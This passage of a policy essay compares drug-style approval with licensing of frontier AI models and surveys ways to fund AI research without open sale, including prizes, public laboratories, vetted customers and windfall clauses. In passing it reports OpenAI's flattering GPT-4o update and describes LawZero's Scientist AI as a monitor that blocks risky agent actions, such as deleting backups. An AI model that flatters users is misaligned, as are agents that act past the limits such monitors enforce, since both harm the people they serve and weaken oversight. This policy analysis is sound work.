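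A three-month review would use up half of a six-month lead if rivals did not have to wait too. If AI research responded to delay as cancer research does, a three-month wait would reduce AI research by about 2% to 6%. This is only a rough guide. The cancer figure includes lost patent time, which matters much less in AI, but it includes no equivalent of the huge computing bills that laboratories must pay while they wait.

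Governments could not easily compensate companies for the delay by granting exclusive rights. Exclusive rights to one model would be worth little, since competitors could build different models that do the same work. Rights to a whole capability, such as advanced programming, would be lucrative but would give one company a monopoly over something that much of the economy uses.

Unlike a drug company, an AI laboratory can use its product before selling it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so a rule covering only sales would miss part of the danger. Drug regulation starts well before the sale. An American company must submit its plans to the regulator before giving a new drug to the first volunteer, and the regulator has 30 days to stop the trial. The equivalent for AI would be a safety check before internal use.

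The people at risk also differ. Most side effects harm patients who chose to take a drug, and volunteers in trials agree to the risk. A cyberattack carried out with an AI model harms people who never bought the model or agreed to the risk. Some medicines also harm people who don't take them, as when overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect others, but drug trials are not designed to measure this kind of harm.

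Rare failures are hard to find in both drugs and AI models. If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no case of a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. If three million test conversations produce no dangerous answer, the rate could still be as high as one in a million. At that rate, a model that answered a billion messages a day would give 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The real number could be higher because attackers deliberately search for prompts that produce dangerous answers, while patients don't try to cause side effects.

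### Approval before sale for AI

The main attraction of an approval rule is that it binds every seller in a country, including foreign companies, so a careful laboratory would not be the only one waiting. The developer would have to show that a model was safe enough before selling it, so a regulator would not have to prove it dangerous after harm had begun. Medicines also show that investors will accept waits far longer than any AI review is likely to need, provided they know the rules in advance and expect the product to be sold eventually.

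Critics can object that nobody can measure a model's safety as clearly as a cancer trial can measure survival. AI laboratories rely on indirect tests, much as some cancer trials rely on blood counts, but doctors have good evidence that blood counts predict survival. Anthropic's quick tests of biological knowledge could not establish whether its models were dangerous, and a regulator that used such tests might approve a harmful model or block a harmless one.

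A medicine also stays the same after approval, while laboratories change their models every few weeks. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was an update to a model already on sale. Requiring approval for every update would delay safety fixes, but exempting updates would let a laboratory make large changes without review.

Delay can also harm people. Patients die while waiting for a drug that works, and software companies would have found fewer flaws if a rule had kept Mythos Preview from Anthropic's defensive partners. Regulators may be too cautious, because the public blames them far more often for approving a harmful product than for holding up a useful one. Large companies can afford long reviews more easily than start-ups, so requiring approval could reduce competition.

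These objections are strongest against a rule for all AI systems, and weaker against one that sets a deadline for each decision and covers only the most capable new models and the changes most likely to make them dangerous. Few start-ups train such models, and a regulator could allow early access for security work, as drug regulators sometimes let seriously ill patients take a medicine before approval. The lack of good tests would remain a problem, but laboratories already face it when they decide for themselves whether to release a model.

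Enforcement would be harder than for medicines. Customs officers can seize unapproved pills, and pharmacies can refuse to stock them. A government could stop businesses from buying access to an unapproved model, but it could do little about a foreign laboratory that published its model as a free download.

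## Proposals to pay for AI research without open sale

If a rule kept frontier models off general sale, money from governments, donors or approved customers could still pay for some of the research. Firms could also promise in advance to share any enormous profits, though that money would arrive much later. Several of these arrangements already exist on a small scale.

### Prizes and purchase commitments

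*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or billions of dollars for major advances in AI safety, such as better ways to see what is happening inside a model. The market may pay too little for this work because, as with the research Arrow described, rivals can copy the results. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes public grants as essential for this reason and suggests that compulsory insurance might also help.

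*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) proposes prizes of at least $1m for socially useful AI and lists 18 earlier prizes in various fields. Sponsors paid 12 of them in full, after a median of three years, and part of another. Two had no winner and three were still running. A $1m prize might attract a university team, but OpenAI spent $1m on research and development every half hour in 2025.

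If a safety project costs $20m and has a 25% chance of winning a prize, the prize must exceed $80m for the project to be worth starting. As with the vaccine commitment, the team's backers have to pay the researchers until the prize is awarded.

Choosing the winner is the hardest part, because a team could train its model to pass the tests without making it safer in use. Judges could keep the tests secret, pay people to attack the model, and hold back part of the money until the model had worked safely for a year or two.

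A government could use an advance purchase commitment, like the one for pneumococcal vaccine, to pay for a whole AI system. It might promise developers whose systems pass an outside safety test $500 a year for each of two million civil servants, for five years. The $5bn total could fund protections that ordinary customers don't value, such as filters against requests for help with weapons. But unless the contract applied the safety standard to all of a developer's models, the developer could sell a safer version to the government than to its other customers.

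*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a technology race and finds that rewarding firms that follow safety measures can speed up development while keeping their choices safe. General subsidies are riskier, because a firm that receives cheap chips can use them to build a more capable model instead of a safer one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies for the more safety-conscious developers don't reliably improve safety unless they are much more careful than their rivals.

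The European Union has already held a competition, though not specifically for safety. In June 2026 the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build a large open model in all 24 official EU languages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* (2026). The prize is up to 2.5% of the capacity of the EU's shared supercomputers for one year, according to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute* (2026). Because the winner receives this computing before building the model, it needs less money from investors than it would if the prize were paid at the end. But the public bears the risk of failure, and there is no second winner to take over.

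### A "CERN for AI"

CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments pay for together. *CERN for AI*, by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, proposes a similar institution to make AI trustworthy, with several research programmes trying different methods. The institution would cost €30bn to €35bn over three years. In a follow-up, *Building CERN for AI*, the think tank expects most of the money to come from core contributions, including from the EU and member countries. It also suggests several levels of membership, so that more countries could join without gaining access to sensitive technology.

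Researchers at a laboratory funded by governments would draw salaries whether or not anyone sold their models, and its managers would lose no customers by withholding one. Both would still have a reason to produce impressive results before governments decided whether to renew the budget.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) distinguishes an "AI Safety Project", which would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models, from a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would help underserved countries use the technology. A single laboratory might struggle to do both, because safety may require it to withhold a model it had promised to share.

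*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes allowing only one international institution to develop the most advanced AI. The institution would have no commercial rivals, but it would hold enormous power, and nobody could compare its work with a competitor's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews this and similar proposals.

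Seven European countries and the European Commission launched a more modest laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), on 2 December 2026, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that it will be a non-profit company owned by a public consortium. It will hire researchers and choose projects that are too expensive for a university and too far from the market for many investors. The French presidency expects the laboratory to have more than €1bn. Private partners, including the chip maker AMD, have promised €800m of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help.

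The countries may also provide 100 million GPU hours a year, equal to about 11,400 AI chips running without a break. EFAI's first themes include models of the physical world and tools for scientific research, so its purpose is much broader than safety. Its founders want both open science and new companies, but have not decided who may reuse the results. It should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

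### LawZero

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for work on neural networks, launched the non-profit laboratory LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) reported that it had 15 staff and that its first $30m was enough for about 18 months. That is about $1.3m a year per employee for all costs, including computing, which is less than OpenAI's average employee received in shares alone.

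LawZero is developing Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that estimates how likely statements are to be true. One use is to supervise AI agents. If an agent tries to delete a company's old backups, Scientist AI could estimate a 3% chance of serious harm and block the deletion because the company allows no more than 1%.

In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300m (about $216m) for more researchers, a Berlin office and a computing centre in Canada (LawZero, 2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives Canada's share as C$150m and Germany's as €100m. LawZero's other backers include the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Nvidia.

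LawZero is a non-profit, so it has no shareholders waiting for a product. It chose this form to be "insulated from market and government pressures", according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But the Canadian and German governments have now promised about seven times what it first raised. Their ministers spoke of jobs and national control of technology as well as safety, so the governments may eventually want benefits for their own industries.

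Scientist AI might also work well and still have little effect, because a laboratory has little reason to install a system that slows its agents unless customers or the law require it.

### Apertus

Apertus is a free, open model that two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built with the national supercomputing centre and published in September 2025. The centre supplied more than ten million GPU hours. The universities' governing board and the telephone company Swisscom (2025) also helped to pay. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* mentions a further CHF 20m for the wider programme, which planned to distribute another 10 to 20 million GPU hours to research projects in 2026. Scientists apply for these hours through open calls.

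People downloaded Apertus more than four million times in its first year, but it remained weak on some important tasks, according to Ibrahim's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026). Version 2.0 is due in 2027 and should be better at programming and mathematics. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* (2026) reports that the team has far less feedback from everyday users than large companies do. Since September, users of an assistant made by the Swiss company Proton have been able to share their conversations with the researchers.

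Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said Switzerland needed its own model because it could not count on access to foreign ones. The American export order of June 2026 had shown how quickly that access could end.

Apertus can continue without sales, and its openness lets outsiders look for faults. As with DeepSeek's models, its makers cannot recall downloaded copies. This matters less while Apertus is well behind the frontier, but that gap also prevents safety researchers from using it to study the newest dangers.

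### The budgets compared with OpenAI's

OpenAI's research and development cost about $53m a day in 2025. The table uses rates of $2 per GPU hour, $1.15 per euro, $1.25 per Swiss franc and $0.72 per Canadian dollar.

| Project | Amount | Period | Time it would cover at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawZero, first funding | $30m | 18 months | 14 hours |
| Apertus and related research | About $45m | Since late 2023 | 21 hours |
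| LawZero, new public money | Up to $216m | Not announced | 4 days |
| EFAI | More than $1.15bn | About five years | 22 days |
| "CERN for AI", proposed | $34.5bn to $40bn | Three years | 1.8 to 2.1 years |

Only the "CERN for AI" would come near a frontier laboratory's budget. Its yearly spending would be 60% to 70% of what OpenAI spent on research in 2025. That comparison is becoming out of date, since Anthropic spent $18.8bn on computing in the first nine months of 2026. One advantage of public laboratories is that a publicly owned supercomputer doesn't have to earn a profit, whereas more than half of OpenAI's research money went to Microsoft, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*.

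### Sale to vetted users

A laboratory could sell a powerful model only to customers who pass a check on their identity and intended use. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, though it also paid part of its partners' bills.

The income depends on how many customers pass. At its rate in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spends about $12bn a year on computing for research and internal use. Split among 200 organisations, that would average about $60m a year each. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that only about 250 customers had brought in $10m or more over 12 months. More than 11,900 had brought in at least $100,000, and if all of them passed, an average of about $1m a year each would cover the cost.

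A laboratory could therefore pay for much of its research by selling to thousands of vetted businesses, but probably not by selling to a few hundred. Each additional customer also adds risk, because its employees may misuse the model or thieves may steal its passwords.

The laboratory has an incentive to approve anyone who pays. A government licensing office would not have this incentive, but it might favour its own country's companies or armed forces. Vetting also shuts out users who could use the model well but can't prove it, such as a small hospital in a poor country.

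### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in *The Windfall Clause* (2020) that AI firms sign a binding promise to give away part of any extreme profits for the good of humanity. The percentage would rise as profits took up a larger share of the world's economic output. Firms would sign before anyone knew which of them would succeed, when the expected cost was low and the goodwill gained might outweigh it.

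For example, a firm might promise 20% of its profits above 1% of world output. With output at $120tn, the threshold is $1.2tn, so a firm that made $2tn in profit would pay $160bn. Alphabet's $100bn profit in 2024 would have been far below the threshold.

The clause cannot replace sales, because its money comes from sales and arrives only after a firm has become enormously successful. The firm might also move its profits to another company, or become so powerful that no court could make it pay.

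Promising part of the prize to charity does little to slow a race. In the earlier example of two firms competing for one prize, giving away a fifth of it cuts every payoff by a fifth, so rushing still earns more than being careful. If the winner gave the money to the loser instead, being careful would earn more against a careful rival once the loser's share passed 37%, and against any rival once it passed 47%. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) suggests that agreements to share the gains could ease the race in this way. Competition authorities might well object to such a deal.

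*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* proposes an earlier contribution, with laboratories committing a percentage of their profits or research hours to safety. Research hours are the better choice for now, because a laboratory that makes a loss has no profits to share.

Anthropic has assigned 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Kahawatungu. The shares are worth about $75bn at the stock-market listing price. The fund doesn't have to wait for extreme profits, but it would lose money if Anthropic withheld a model and the share price fell.

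### Who would bear the loss from a halt

Some researchers want governments to halt frontier development until it can be done safely. Under one version, the United States and China would lead an agreement to limit the computing power used in training and ban dangerous research. Inspectors would track AI chips to catch cheating, and people could keep using existing AI systems.

| Group | What they would keep | What they could lose |
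|---|---|---|
| Employees | Salaries already paid, money from shares already sold | Jobs, value of unsold shares |
| Shareholders | Money from shares already sold | Much of the value that depends on future models |
| Lenders | Interest and repayments already received | Part of their loans, if a laboratory fails and its chips sell for little |
| Suppliers | Payment for what they have delivered | New orders, and later payments if a laboratory fails |

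Shareholders would be the first to lose money and would probably lose the most. Among suppliers, small cloud companies could suffer more than Google or Amazon, which have other income. Anthropic has agreed to pay $86bn to rent Nvidia chips from companies such as Nscale and Lambda, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

A halt that let existing models stay on sale would be much less damaging than a ban on all sales. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing and its costs followed the earlier estimates, the $237bn it had after the listing would last about five years. The money might last longer, because Anthropic could move chips from training to serving customers, and the company said demand exceeded its computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Its customers would also have no newer model to switch to if the halt applied to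 every laboratory.

Proposals for a halt concentrate on enforcement, and few, if any, seem to include a detailed plan for compensation. There are precedents for compensation in other industries. In 2021, Germany agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4bn over its decision to close nuclear power stations early.

Paying researchers would be fairly cheap. A $1m cash salary for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would cost $5.3bn a year, and the government could ask them to work on safety in return. Compensating the company's shareholders would cost much more, about $750bn if its value fell by half. Promising compensation would also encourage people to invest in research that a government might later have to stop.

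### Do governments pay enough and choose well?

The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* (2026) compares the EU's plan for up to seven large computing centres with the more than $600bn that big American technology companies intended to spend on data centres in one year. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (2026) reports that the EU expects private investors to provide two thirds of the €30bn, and that only about €1bn had been committed by July. CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) describes a larger plan from November, which also covers quantum computing.

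These sums are small for building frontier models but large for studying safety. If the one week Anthropic reported was typical, its safety research used computing worth roughly $720m a year. EFAI's budget of about $230m a year could pay for nearly a third of that, and a "CERN for AI" could pay for it at least 16 times over. Public researchers would still need access to private models, but a law or a funding contract could require companies to provide it.

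Officials may also choose projects for political reasons. Scientists can make many of the decisions instead, as EFAI intends. Several smaller grants are also less likely to fail together than one large award. Private investors make mistakes too, but a company closes when it runs out of money, while a government can keep funding a failing project for years to avoid embarrassment.

### National rivalry

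State money can turn a race between companies into one between countries. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that EFAI's founders want to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026) reports that French President Emmanuel Macron said of AI, "we want to win this race", at the Paris conference where the founders launched EFAI.

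CERN's founding agreement rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. An AI laboratory could copy the first rule, but publishing a dangerous model would help the people the laboratory was trying to stop. It could instead publish its safety methods and keep its models secret. This arrangement would reassure a rival country only if that country could send inspectors or join the laboratory, and the members would then have to trust that country with sensitive technology.

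### Private rivals that carry on

A public laboratory could also add one more competitor. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which dividing the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. A public laboratory that tried to build the best AI model might have the same effect, but one that studied safety and gave its methods to everyone would not have to compete.

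Private firms could ignore those methods if they were expensive to use. The same paper describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely when the risk of a shared disaster is low, but not when it is high. If real firms behaved like this, a public laboratory could slow them by producing convincing evidence that the risk was high. Firms that didn't believe the evidence would keep racing unless a rule that applied to all firms made them wait.
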